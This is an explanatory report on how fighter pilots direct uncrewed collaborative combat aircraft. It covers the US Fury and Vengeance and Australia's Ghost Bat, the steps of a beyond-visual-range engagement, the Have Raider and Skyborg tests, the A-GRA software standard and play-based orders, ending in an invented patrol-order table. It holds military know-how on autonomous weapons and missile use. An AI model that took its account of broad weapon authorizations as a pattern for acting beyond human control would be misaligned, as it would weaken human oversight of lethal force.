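# Fighter pilots directing collaborative combat aircraft from the cockpit

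## What is a collaborative combat aircraft, and what does its pilot command?

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies itself and carries out tasks assigned by a person in another aircraft or on the ground. Air forces also call it a loyal wingman or an autonomous wingman. The term "wingman" comes from crewed flying, where it means a pilot who flies in formation with a leader, guards the leader's blind side and attacks the targets the leader assigns. The U.S. Air Force plans for a pilot to command the CCA while flying a nearby fighter.

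Air forces want these aircraft largely because fighters are expensive and therefore few. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees fighter purchases for the U.S. Air Force, told reporters in June 2026 that the service was meeting or beating its goal of one-third the price of an F-35 stealth fighter, or less than roughly $30 million per aircraft. The exact price is secret. Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes* gives an estimate of $20 million for the air vehicle, excluding mission equipment. An air force can use these aircraft to add missiles and sensors to a formation without adding pilots, and can send them ahead into airspace where it would hesitate to send a person.

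### The American and Australian aircraft

Two American designs have reached production. Anduril Industries, a defense technology company, builds the FQ-44A Fury, and General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, the maker of the Reaper drone, builds the FQ-42A Vengeance. According to GovConWire, F stands for fighter and Q for uncrewed, and prototypes carry an additional Y, as in YFQ-44A. Gen. Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, describes the mission of the first batch, called Increment 1, as air-to-air, meaning combat against other aircraft. The Air Force eventually wants CCAs that can also bomb ground targets, scout, and jam enemy radars.

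The two designs differ most plainly in where they carry their weapons. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, points out that the Fury carries them under its wings, while the Vengeance can also carry them in an internal bay. A missile on an external mount adds drag and reflects radar energy, so an aircraft with a bay can stay harder to detect while armed. Rogoway thinks this could decide whether a CCA survives at the front of a fight, though he adds that much about both designs remains unknown. Anduril's Fury began as an uncrewed opponent for training fighter pilots, while the Vengeance belongs to a General Atomics family of drones that share a common core. Both prototypes have now launched a missile at a simulated aircraft that exists only as data, the Fury in July 2026 and the Vengeance in November.

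Australia's aircraft is the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, which Boeing's Australian subsidiary developed with the Royal Australian Air Force. It is 38 feet long, with a wingspan of 24 feet, a top speed of Mach 0.9 (nine-tenths of the speed of sound) and a range of about 2,000 nautical miles, according to New Atlas' *Boeing's Ghost Bat drone drops first precision bomb over California*. Ground crews can swap the whole nose for one with different sensors or payloads. The current version has no internal weapons bay, so when a Ghost Bat shot down a target drone in December 2025, it carried its single missile on a pylon below the left side of the fuselage, according to TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. Boeing expects later versions to hold two air-to-air missiles or four small bombs inside. Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground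 strike* (2026) reported on December 1 that the aircraft had released its first guided bomb, extending its role to ground attack.

All of these aircraft depend on two layers of software. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely along a commanded path. It moves the control surfaces, sets the throttle and holds speed and height, much as an advanced autopilot does. Mission autonomy turns a tactical order into routes, sensor use and positioning. If a pilot orders a wingman to guard a stretch of sky to the north, the mission autonomy works out where to patrol, which way to point the radar and when to turn, and the flight autonomy flies the resulting path. The U.S. Air Force buys mission autonomy separately from the aircraft. Every supplier must comply with the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard that lets different mission autonomy software run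 on different airframes.

### Where the programs stand in December 2026

On June 17, 2026, the Air Force awarded both American companies contracts for final development and production. It expects to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in all, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The contracts cover the first three production lots, and Helfrich did not say how the Air Force will divide them. The awards came four months early and less than a year after the first flights of the Vengeance in August 2025 and the Fury in October. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in California in April 2026, and General Atomics' prototypes stayed on the ground for about six weeks before flying again with a software fix. Helfrich said that the crash played no part in the decision to award two contracts.

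The intermediate target dates from September, when Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced plans to have at least 500 CCAs in service by 2032, as AVweb's *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032* reported. The total in the headline of MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032* combines those 500 CCAs with 500 Massed Modular Aircraft, a cheaper type that the Air Force wants as a successor to the Reaper. That total is separate from the eventual fleet of 1,000 CCAs, which has no such date. The size of that fleet comes from a 2023 planning assumption by Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, who allotted a notional two CCAs to each of 500 fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time that he had also spoken of as many as five per fighter and did not claim to know the final ratio. For the pilot, this ratio matters at least as much as the fleet's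 size because it determines how many aircraft one person may have to direct.

Congress has not yet approved the money for the first large purchase. For fiscal 2027, the Air Force requested $996.5 million to buy aircraft, $150 million in advance funding for the following year's purchases and $1.37 billion for research and development, or about $2.52 billion in total. Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026) gives the total as $2.37 billion, which appears to leave out the advance funding. A stopgap law funds the government until December 11, 2026, largely at the previous year's levels. General Atomics is building aircraft at its own financial risk, Airforce Technology reported, and says it can deliver up to six a month. Meink's target of 500 depends on budgets that Congress has not yet passed.

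The Air Force is further behind in choosing software than in choosing an airframe. Six companies may compete to supply mission autonomy, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) hold contracts for a first six-month phase that began in June. The Air Force will then narrow the field and plans to pick one main supplier by summer 2027. Flight tests before then may therefore use software that the front-line aircraft will not carry, which limits how far the results apply to those aircraft.

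Pilots of the F-22 Raptor, a single-seat stealth fighter, will be the first to direct American CCAs from the air, according to Trevithick's *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (2026). An F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A for the first time in October 2026. About three weeks later, several CCAs flew in formation and practiced long-range air combat tactics together, according to Stassis's *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (2026). Both American types are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026).

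Australia is working on a smaller scale. In December 2025 its government announced about $930 million for collaborative air capabilities, including six operational Ghost Bats in the improved Block 2 version and a Block 3 prototype. Boeing already had an order for at least three Block 2 aircraft, and the Royal Australian Air Force had acquired eight earlier prototypes. *Australia prepares for next batch of 'Ghost Bat' warplane buddy drones* (Arthur, 2026) reported that, by February 2026, the air force was on track to have 10 operational Ghost Bats by 2028. The United States has not selected the Ghost Bat for its own program.

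### An air engagement, step by step

Because the first American CCAs are air-to-air aircraft, the pilot's orders to them have to fit into the sequence of an air battle. Fighter pilots with modern missiles try to win beyond visual range, shooting at aircraft they see only as symbols on a display. Even at long range they have little time, because two jets flying toward each other at Mach 0.9 at high altitude close at about 17 nautical miles a minute and cover a 50-nautical-mile gap in roughly three minutes.

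The sequence begins with detection. A fighter's radar sends out radio energy and measures what returns, while passive sensors pick up an opponent's heat or radar emissions. Other aircraft share their contacts over a datalink. Meanwhile, the pilot holds a place in the formation, chooses which part of the sky the radar should search, listens to a controller on the radio and keeps track of fuel. The pilot of a stealth fighter must also consider whether transmitting with the radar will reveal the aircraft.

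Before treating a contact on the display as a target, the pilot needs to know whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral. Establishing this is called combat identification. The fighter can send a coded electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft with working equipment will answer. A missing reply alone does not prove that the contact is hostile, because an airliner or a friendly jet with a broken transponder will not answer either. The pilot therefore compares it with other evidence, such as where the contact came from, how it is flying and what other crews report, while the distance between the contact and the fighter shrinks.

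The pilot then decides whether to attack. The rules of engagement, which are orders on when force may be used and against which targets, must permit the shot. The formation must divide the targets so that two aircraft do not fire at the same opponent and leave another untargeted. The pilot also judges whether the missile can reach the target, how many missiles remain, and whether an opponent could shoot first.

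To launch a missile, the pilot selects the weapon and the target, often climbs or accelerates so the missile starts higher or faster, and presses the release. The American tests and Australia's air-to-air shot used the AIM-120 Advanced Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile (AMRAAM), which is about 12 feet long and is the standard long-range missile of American fighters. Its rocket motor burns for only a few seconds, after which the missile coasts and loses speed with every turn, so its useful range varies greatly. It can hit a distant target that keeps flying straight at the shooter, but the same target may escape if it turns and runs early.

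After launch the pilot usually has to support the missile. The AIM-120 uses its own motion sensors to steer toward a predicted meeting point, but the target may turn, so the launching aircraft keeps tracking it and transmits corrections. Near the end the missile switches on a small radar in its nose and homes in alone. Until then the pilot wants to keep the target within the aircraft radar's field of view without flying any closer to it than necessary. These aims conflict, so pilots commonly compromise by turning to one side until the target is near the edge of that field of view. They watch a countdown to when the missile no longer needs corrections, and look for signs of an incoming enemy missile.

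Finally, the pilot turns hard to get away from any incoming weapons. During the turn, the pilot looks for other threats, checks where friendly aircraft are, tries to find out whether the missile hit, and decides whether to attack again or go home.

A wingman could take over part of this work. It might search ahead of the fighter with its own radar, or carry the missile closer while the pilot stays at a safer distance. Different aircraft can also carry out different steps. In the Australian shot of December 2025, the Ghost Bat launched the missile while flying as wingman to an E-7A Wedgetail, a large radar aircraft, and TWZ could not establish whether the Ghost Bat or another aircraft had found and tracked the target. Dividing the work means the pilot must also track where the wingman is, what it has detected, what it is about to do and whether it has interpreted the order as the pilot meant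 it.

### Flying, ordering and authorizing

Reports about these aircraft use "control" for three different activities. One is remote flying, in which a person elsewhere steers the aircraft and corrects its path from moment to moment. This takes nearly continuous attention and a datalink with little delay, and a pilot already flying a fighter has no hand free to do it. Flight autonomy is meant to remove this task. The Air Force counted it among the subjects of the YFQ-42A's first test flight, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force details first test flight of YFQ-42A*.

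When giving tactical orders, the pilot states what the drone wingman should do, and the software works out how. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes a test that General Atomics announced in February 2026. An F-22 pilot told an MQ-20 Avenger to perform tactical maneuvers, change its waypoints, fly a patrol and carry out simulated engagements. The Avenger is an older jet drone and was standing in for a future CCA. American officials compare the pilot to a quarterback, the player in American football who calls the play for teammates to run.

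Weapon authorization is a person's decision that permits a wingman to release a weapon. It may be the simplest of the three to carry out, perhaps a single press of a button. But the pilot must know more before giving it, because he or she needs good reason to believe that the target is an enemy and that the rules allow the shot. The pilot also can't recall an AIM-120 after launch, whereas a badly chosen patrol route can be corrected a minute later.

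Success in one of these activities does not establish success in another. The October flight with the YFQ-44A showed that an F-22 pilot could give one CCA tactical orders, directing it through maneuvers and simulated combat tasks that the Air Force has not described in detail. The pilot authorized no live weapon and directed only one aircraft, while the 2023 planning assumption was two. The formation flight that followed is evidence about mission autonomy, but the result was announced by Shield AI, which has an interest in it because its Hivemind software flew the aircraft, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. The Ghost Bat's bomb drop did involve a real authorization, but UA.News' *Boeing Ghost Bat drone drops bomb in US for first time* reports that it came from a person at a ground control station, who had no aircraft of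 their own to fly or defend.

A pilot might also give a narrow authorization, approving one missile at one named target, or a broad one, setting limits of place, time and type of target and letting the wingman shoot within them. In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force promises that a human operator will always decide whether to release a weapon. In the same announcement, Gen. Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most critical weapons programs, described aircraft that carry out the firing sequence on their own "within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true of either kind of authorization. But a pilot who names a single target has judged the particular aircraft that the missile will hit, while a pilot who sets broad limits may have judged only a category, which the software applies to an aircraft the pilot has perhaps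 never looked at.

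## What did Have Raider and Skyborg show?

Before the Air Force began buying CCAs, its research laboratory, AFRL, helped run two efforts to develop the software those aircraft would need. In Have Raider, an F-16 with pilots aboard stood in for an uncrewed wingman, first in 2015 and again in a series that Lockheed Martin announced in April 2017. In Skyborg, which the Air Force made a priority program in 2019, the same autonomy software flew on two types of uncrewed jet. The two efforts showed that software could hold formation with a lead aircraft, replan a strike around a new threat and move to a different airframe in under two months. They showed much less about how a pilot would direct such aircraft, because none of the published accounts describes a person giving orders while also fighting.

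### Flying formation with a crewed leader

Have Raider used VISTA (the Variable Stability In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft), a modified two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other airplanes. Testers call an aircraft that stands in for another a surrogate. The U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School in California has operated VISTA since 2001, partly to let students feel both good and dangerous handling, according to AFRL's *Modified NF-16 Helps Accelerate Tactical Autonomy Development*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the aircraft, since rebuilt as the X-62, intercepted a crewed T-38 jet 27 times under AI control during eight flights in 2026.

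Lockheed Martin (2017), whose Skunk Works development division took part in Have Raider, described the first series only briefly. The F-16 flew in formation with a lead aircraft, carried out a ground-attack mission and then rejoined the leader automatically. *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016), an Air Force major's doctoral thesis on test safety, explained how the formation flying worked. The thesis did not name the project, but *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) identified it as Have Raider.

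The leader and the wingman were the same type of aircraft, and each carried a communication pod under a wing. Through the pods' datalink, the wingman received the leader's current position and its projected position several seconds later. The wingman's software compared these with the wingman's own position and steered to keep an assigned place, which could be about one nautical mile directly to the leader's side, several thousand feet behind, or somewhere in between. The software had to anticipate the leader's turns and adjust. Because the leader's position arrived by radio, the flights did not show whether a wingman could find and follow its leader with its own sensors.

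The lead pilot could move the wingman to another place in the formation by pressing a button, which sent a message over the datalink, or by rocking the wings, which the software recognized from the leader's position data. To turn the whole formation, the lead pilot could only use maneuvers, which were more abrupt so that the software would not confuse them with a request to change places. Other buttons told the wingman to circle in a holding pattern, follow a preplanned route or return to formation. This was already a simple form of tactical direction, since the pilot chose the behavior and the software flew it.

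The ground attack is harder to assess because Montes, who left out sensitive details, mentions the route and the return but no target selection or weapon release. The first series is therefore good evidence that the F-16 could leave its leader and come back, but weak evidence that it could carry out an attack in between.

Of all the Have Raider and Skyborg flights, these come closest to what the Air Force now plans, because a pilot in one aircraft gave orders to another. But that pilot flew straight lines and turns from a test plan. The plan required daylight, clear weather and a height of at least 5,000 feet above the ground, and engineers followed each flight from a control room. The lead pilot had no opponent to find or missile to avoid, so the flights could not show whether a pilot would have time to press those buttons in a fight.

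### Replanning a strike

In the second series, the F-16 had to plan its own mission. Lockheed Martin's *Unmanned Military Case Study* lists the tasks: plan a ground attack automatically, carry out tasks according to an operator's priorities, replan to reduce exposure to threats, fly in formation, follow a route, and rejoin the leader. The operator set the priorities, and the software turned them into a sequence of actions and a path. In CCA terms, this series tested mission autonomy, while the first had mostly tested flight autonomy.

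*Military Drones Can Now Deal With Threats on Their Own*, in Air & Space Magazine, gives the most informative account. VISTA, an F-16, took off with orders to attack a ground target. During the flight, it received a message that the lead aircraft had detected an unexpected surface-to-air missile site, which existed only in simulation. The software chose a new route around the site and continued the attack. The testers then added more missile sites and targets, which could make a plan from a few minutes earlier dangerous or incomplete. In this example, the software had to respond sensibly to a correct warning. The aircraft did not have to detect anything itself, despite the article's title and its description of a drone that detects threats.

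The testers also introduced problems within the formation, which Lockheed Martin lists as capability failures, route deviations and loss of communication. When an aircraft loses a capability it needs for the attack, the software has to change the plan or give up the task. A route deviation takes the aircraft off its planned path, so the timing and the rest of the route may no longer work. The team tested loss of communication by cutting the datalink, which left the F-16 to continue without new orders. Lockheed Martin counted all of this as a success but did not describe in its release what the aircraft did in each case. A wingman could be following its instructions whether it flies home or continues an attack.

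Some of the school's student test pilots, who were already experienced fliers, then flew the same missions. They met the same threats without knowing what was coming or how the software had responded. This was a sensible way to test whether the software did as well as a trained person with the same information. The results were still under evaluation when Air & Space Magazine published its article. Whitcomb, Lockheed Martin's program manager, said that the computer could follow the concept of operations for a mission "perfectly". That is useful in a wingman, because a leader needs to predict what it will do. But following a plan is different from exercising judgment, and a human pilot who departed from the plan might have had a good reason.

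The second series gave the wingman harder work than the first, but it was less realistic about the person in command. According to Air & Space Magazine, the "lead aircraft" was on the ground and sent its commands by datalink, so whoever gave the orders was not also flying or fighting. Lockheed Martin nevertheless claims that effective teaming reduces a pilot's heavy mental workload. It offers no measurements, and this test could not have produced them because nobody was in the leader's cockpit. Lockheed Martin called Have Raider a demonstration rather than an operational test and expected some parts of the software to need years of further work.

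### A pilot aboard the "uncrewed" aircraft

The F-16 carried two pilots in the first series, although Vice's *Robotic Fighter Jets Fly Into Mock Combat* called it "pilotless". The evaluator pilot flew it by hand to the starting point of each maneuver, selected a mode for the software and switched the software on. This pilot could also set an altitude difference between the two aircraft as a safety margin. The safety pilot watched and could take over instantly by touching the flight controls. Lockheed Martin's release on the second series does not mention a crew, but VISTA is designed for a safety pilot to recover the aircraft when an experiment goes wrong.

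The safety pilot was the main protection against a collision, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Lockheed Martin wrote that the first series linked the formation software with an automatic collision avoidance system "to ensure safe, coordinated teaming", and the two did use the same position data. But the safety plan that Montes reproduces required the crews to put the avoidance system in standby on both aircraft before they maneuvered in formation. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the system only recorded when it would have acted.

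Having a person aboard makes it possible to test unproven software close to another aircraft, and much of the test is still real. The software had to control a real jet in moving air, using data sent over a real radio link. If the safety pilot stayed off the controls throughout a turn, the software flew that turn. It is less certain how the software would have performed without a safety pilot. Lockheed Martin published no count of takeovers, so readers cannot tell how often, if ever, the safety pilot stepped in. A human also put the aircraft in position before the software began each maneuver, and restrictions on speed and structural load kept the aircraft away from its performance limits.

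The people aboard could also look out of the window, an advantage that a CCA lacks. Hobbs and colleagues relied on this in their safety analysis of Have Leash, a hypothetical later test in which a neural network would fly the wingman. If a sensor gave the wrong position, the software might steer toward the leader while calculating that it was at a safe distance. The safety pilot could see the mistake and correct it. An uncrewed aircraft needs some other independent check, and a flight that relies on a safety pilot does not show that this other check works.

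The crew of a surrogate may also do part of the leader's job. In the first Have Raider series, the pilots aboard the wingman chose whether it would respond to button messages or maneuvers. In Have Leash, a test pilot aboard the wingman would select and send commands on the leader's behalf. This arrangement suits a test of flying software, but it relieves the lead pilot of some of the work of directing a CCA. Montes reports that the testers asked the Have Raider pilots how useful the system might be in service. Any favorable comment from a lead pilot would carry less weight, because that pilot knew that two colleagues aboard the wingman were watching it.

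### One autonomy core on two uncrewed jets

Skyborg took the pilots out of the aircraft and started over with simpler behavior. Its main product was the autonomy core system, which C4ISRNET's *The Air Force's first Skyborg autonomous drone prototype made its first flight* (2021) describes as hardware and software that let a drone operate without a person physically flying it. The core first flew on April 29, 2021, aboard a small uncrewed jet, the Kratos UTAP-22 Mako, from Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. Scott (2021) reported three flights there by May 5.

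The first flight lasted two hours and ten minutes. According to AFRL, the core followed navigation commands, performed coordinated maneuvers, and stayed within its geofences (boundaries drawn in software that the aircraft must not cross) and the flight envelope (the range of speeds, heights and loads that the airframe can safely bear). These tasks mostly involve flight autonomy. The core had no reported target to attack or missile site to avoid, so the flight was tactically less ambitious than the second Have Raider series four years earlier. But it was a stronger test in another way, because nobody was aboard to take over the controls.

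AFRL reports that people monitored the UTAP-22 from command stations on the ground and in the air. It does not say who sent the navigation commands or describe a fighter pilot leading the drone. The airborne station shows that a person in another aircraft could monitor the core, which is much less demanding than directing it in combat.

On June 24, the core flew for two and a half hours on an MQ-20 Avenger, the jet drone that later stood in for a CCA under an F-22 pilot's command. AFRL's *Skyborg Successfully Integrates into Orange Flag Large Force Test Event* (2021) says that a safety pilot first brought the Avenger to steady, level flight at altitude, and the operator then passed control to the core. The Avenger has no cockpit, so the safety pilot worked remotely and could step in only through a datalink. The core repeated the behaviors from Florida while people monitored it from a ground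 station. Although the flight took place during a large exercise in California, AFRL describes no task that the Avenger performed for a crewed aircraft.

The October 26 flight added a second Avenger. Edwards AFB's *Skyborg Demonstrates Unmanned-Unmanned Autonomous Teaming at Orange Flag* reports that the two aircraft exchanged messages to coordinate their flying while a ground station again monitored them. If drones can keep clear of each other and divide the airspace between themselves, a pilot leading several of them can give one order to the group and leave the spacing to the drones. But the flight tested only the link between the drones. After each of the three events, the Air Force said that teaming with crewed aircraft would come in later experiments.

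### Why the software had to be portable

The Skyborg team moved the autonomy core from the UTAP-22 to the Avenger in less than two months and used the same software release on both. The two aircraft came from different manufacturers and differed greatly in design. Maj. Gen. Heather Pringle, who then commanded AFRL, said the flights demonstrated "the portability of the Government-owned autonomy core".

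If only the manufacturer's own software can fly an aircraft, the Air Force has to go back to that manufacturer for every change in tactics and start again when it buys a different airframe. The problem grows when the aircraft are cheap enough that the Air Force expects to lose some and replace them with newer types. Kratos, Boeing and General Atomics all held contracts to deliver drones for Skyborg, according to The War Zone's *First Test Flight Of Skyborg's "Computer Brain" Flown On UTAP-22 Loyal Wingman* (2021). With a portable software core, the Air Force could choose an airframe on its merits and keep the software it had already tested.

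Have Raider did some of the preparatory work for Skyborg. Its second series used Open Mission Systems, an Air Force standard for connecting software components from different companies. Michael Coy, an AFRL computer engineer, said the standard let the team insert new components quickly. The team made those changes on the same aircraft, and Skyborg later ran one set of software on different aircraft.

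AFRL's *Skyborg* records that the program concluded and transitioned into the CCA program, which kept the aim of portability. The government owned Skyborg's autonomy core, whereas for CCAs it owns the A-GRA standard and companies write mission autonomy to fit it. This lets the Air Force replace a software supplier without replacing its aircraft. AFRL does not specify which parts of the Skyborg core's design went into A-GRA.

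The 2021 flights support this approach for basic flying. An order to go to a point or stay inside a boundary is much the same for any jet, even if the control movements differ. Air combat tactics depend more on the aircraft. How close a wingman should get to an opponent depends on how fast the wingman is, how tightly it can turn, how far its radar reaches and how easily the opponent can detect it. Software that meets a common standard may run on both the Fury and the Vengeance but still need different tactics for each. A pilot leading one of each would have to know how their responses to the same order might differ.

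## How does a pilot's order become something the wingman does?

An order to a CCA passes through a screen, a radio link and two layers of software before the aircraft responds. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit working out how the U.S. Air Force will use CCAs, described this sequence on a panel transcribed in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). The pilot enters a command on a tablet, a datalink carries it to the mission autonomy software, and messages come back so the pilot can check whether the wingman is doing what the pilot meant. The order can go wrong at every stage, and some errors are much harder to notice than others.

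### From the screen to the maneuver

The pilot gives orders through the pilot vehicle interface, which is the screen, controls and software for directing a wingman from a cockpit. The pilot selects a wingman, a task and a few settings, such as an area on a map, and the interface turns them into a message that the wingman's software can read. A well-designed interface can reject an impossible entry, such as an altitude the aircraft can't reach. It is much less likely to catch a valid order sent to the wrong wingman, or a patrol area that a pilot in a hard turn has drawn ten miles too far east.

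The message then crosses the datalink, which does not have to run directly between the two aircraft. In a test described in General Atomics' *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026), a pilot in an F-35 on the ground sent commands to an airborne MQ-20 through satellites in low orbit. Messages can arrive late or not at all, and jamming can cut the link. Even a short delay matters for some orders. At Mach 0.9 a wingman covers about 1.4 nautical miles in ten seconds, so a delay of that length changes the path it flies after "turn north now" but has almost no effect on the path it flies after "patrol this area". Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* reports one participant's view that integrating the software with older hardware and datalinks has been harder than creating it.

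Once the order arrives, the mission autonomy has to work out what it requires. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) describes one way to do this, though it is a research design and not the software aboard today's CCAs. In this design, a planning program compares the order with a stored description of the tasks the aircraft can perform. It then either fills in the missing steps or reports why it can't produce a workable plan, for instance because the target lies beyond the aircraft's fuel range. A plan that satisfies every word of the order but not the pilot's purpose is a more troublesome failure, because nothing has malfunctioned and so no warning appears.

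The flight autonomy then flies the plan, keeping the aircraft within its safe limits. If the mission autonomy commands a turn tighter than the airframe can withstand, the flight autonomy must widen it, and the wingman may reach its position late. These checks protect the aircraft, but they do not catch tactical mistakes such as a patrol in the wrong place.

Conditions in flight differ from what the plan assumed. Helfrich, who oversees the program, told the panel that the software had behaved in flight as it did in simulation, but that his team was still learning to account for winds and wind shear. Equipment can also fail, and an opponent can do something the planner didn't foresee. The design by Miller and colleagues included a separate program for adjusting the plan from moment to moment. A pilot who dislikes the adjustments can send a new order but cannot take over the stick. Anduril's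 chief engineer told Aerospace America that the company deliberately avoided building the Fury around a remote stick and throttle.

Finally, the wingman reports back. A useful report has to distinguish between an order received, an order accepted, a task under way and a task completed. If the wingman has only accepted a patrol but the pilot thinks it is already on station, the pilot will believe that an unwatched gap is covered. If the wingman does something unexpected, the pilot has to work out why before choosing a response. The pilot needs to resend the order if it didn't arrive, reword it if the software interpreted it differently than intended, or give the job to another aircraft if the wingman was unable to comply.

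### One standard, several suppliers

Different companies supply mission autonomy and flight autonomy. A-GRA, the government-owned standard, specifies how the two layers connect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* explains that every compliant aircraft must have its own flight autonomy, and every compliant mission autonomy program must be able to connect to it. A supplier can therefore change how a wingman patrols without reworking the software that keeps it in the air.

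In February 2026 the U.S. Air Force named the first two pairings of mission autonomy software and aircraft in *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. RTX Collins, an aerospace supplier, was testing its software on General Atomics' YFQ-42A, and Shield AI, a software company, was testing its own on Anduril's YFQ-44A. Collins' software, Sidekick, flew the YFQ-42A for four hours under a single operator on the ground, according to the company's account as reported in Oxford (2026), *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program*.

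The YFQ-44A flight was a more demanding test of the standard. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) reports that the aircraft took off and flew itself to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind software took over for a series of tests. The aircraft then switched to Anduril's Lattice and repeated the tests before landing. This is good evidence that two suppliers' software can work through the same connection on one airframe. Anduril did not say how closely the two programs' maneuvers matched, which a pilot would want to know.

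There was less flight evidence for the opposite case, in which one program flies both types of CCA. Ben Bradley, a retired Air Force pilot who works for Shield AI, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in March that Hivemind flew the General Atomics aircraft in simulation because there was not enough time to flight-test every combination. Hivemind had also flown the older MQ-20.

Estimates of how quickly the Air Force can change software differ. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* says software can be swapped between aircraft "in hours rather than months", while Bradley says integrating Hivemind with a new aircraft takes weeks. Both figures could be right if the shorter one applies to software that engineers have already adapted to the airframe. The mid-flight change needed no such work because both programs were already aboard.

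The February pairings left open who will supply the front-line aircraft. The six competitors are Anduril, Collins, Shield AI, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, and the U.S. Air Force can buy software licenses from any of them over six years. Under the contracts, it will pay the full license fee only if the software meets its users' needs, so a supplier could lose money if an operator complains that a wingman is confusing.

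A common standard should let pilots control different CCAs through the same screen. Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, told the February panel that an F-22 or any other controlling aircraft should be able to use an updated or new CCA immediately. But Jensen said that the airframes and mission autonomy programs are "not equal", and that his unit would have to learn each one's strengths.

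### Orders as plays

The American comparison of the pilot with a quarterback had appeared in research by 2002, when Miller and colleagues used it in work for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA wanted one person to control five or more armed drones in a realistic simulation. Miller and colleagues noted that a quarterback names a play instead of commanding every step the other players take. His teammates already know the play's purpose, their own parts in it and how much they may vary them. For a CCA, a play is a named, pre-planned behavior that a person calls up with a few settings instead of steering the aircraft.

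The pilot and the wingman need the same definition of the play. The 2002 design used a hierarchy of tasks for this. "Perform mission" divided into combat air patrol, air attack and ground attack. Ground attack divided into flying in, attacking and flying out, with an optional step for suppressing air defenses, which the drones could do with a decoy, a second attack or help from artillery. The person could give an order at the top and leave everything below it to the software, or go down several levels and make more of the choices. Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argued in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* that delegation to machines depends on this kind of shared hierarchy. The person decides how much detail to give, depending partly on the time available.

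Miller's *Delegation Architectures* distinguishes five kinds of instruction. A supervisor can set a goal, prescribe a plan, name things to avoid, name things the plan must include, or state priorities among outcomes. Each gives the subordinate a different duty. A wingman given a goal should achieve it by any available means, while one given a plan should follow it regardless of the outcome. In either case, the wingman should report if it can't comply. Suppose opponents fly around the end of a patrol line. A wingman told to keep them away from a tanker should leave the line to block them, but one told to fly the line should stay on it. If the pilot wants the tanker protected but only orders the wingman to fly the line, the wingman will stay there when it is needed elsewhere.

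The amount of input also varies. For example, a pilot might want two wingmen to fly the same oval track, half a lap apart.

- With waypoint commands, the pilot might place four points for each aircraft, or eight in all, and then set heights, speeds and timing. The paths are predictable almost to the mile, but the aircraft will keep flying them after the reason for the patrol has gone.
- With single tasks, the pilot selects a wingman, chooses "patrol" and marks an area, then does the same for the other. That takes six inputs. The software picks each track, so the pilot knows roughly where each aircraft will be but still has to arrange the spacing between them.
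- With a team-level play, the pilot chooses "two-ship patrol" and marks one area. Two inputs are enough if the play already specifies which aircraft take part. The pilot can predict that the area will have a patrol, but not which wingman will be at which end of it at a given moment.

In Miller's prototype, a person could plan an attack on an airfield by several aircraft with as few as five selections: a target, a home base, a staging point, a rendezvous and, presumably, the play itself. The prototype was a planning tool for someone on the ground, which the 2002 team built first because it demanded less of the user. The result shows how much a play can shorten the process of giving an order, but not that a pilot could make five selections in a turning fighter.

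Some experimental evidence supports letting people mix the methods. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) reported three experiments in which people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, waypoints or both. The flexible interface improved performance. Capture the flag is very different from air combat, but it also involves an opponent who interferes with the plan.

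### A patrol order in detail

The order below is an invented example and does not copy any real aircraft's menu. An F-22 pilot is protecting a tanker, expects opponents from the north, and wants one wingman to watch a gap on that side.

| Part of the order | What the pilot chose | What the software filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A box 20 nautical miles from north to south and 10 across | Route to the box, track inside it, turning points and speed |
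| Facing | North | Direction of the legs and timing of the turns |
| Altitude band | 25,000 to 30,000 feet | Exact height, and changes to avoid other aircraft |
| Sensor policy | Passive sensors only; ask before using radar | Where to point the sensors, and how to combine their contacts with those from the datalink |
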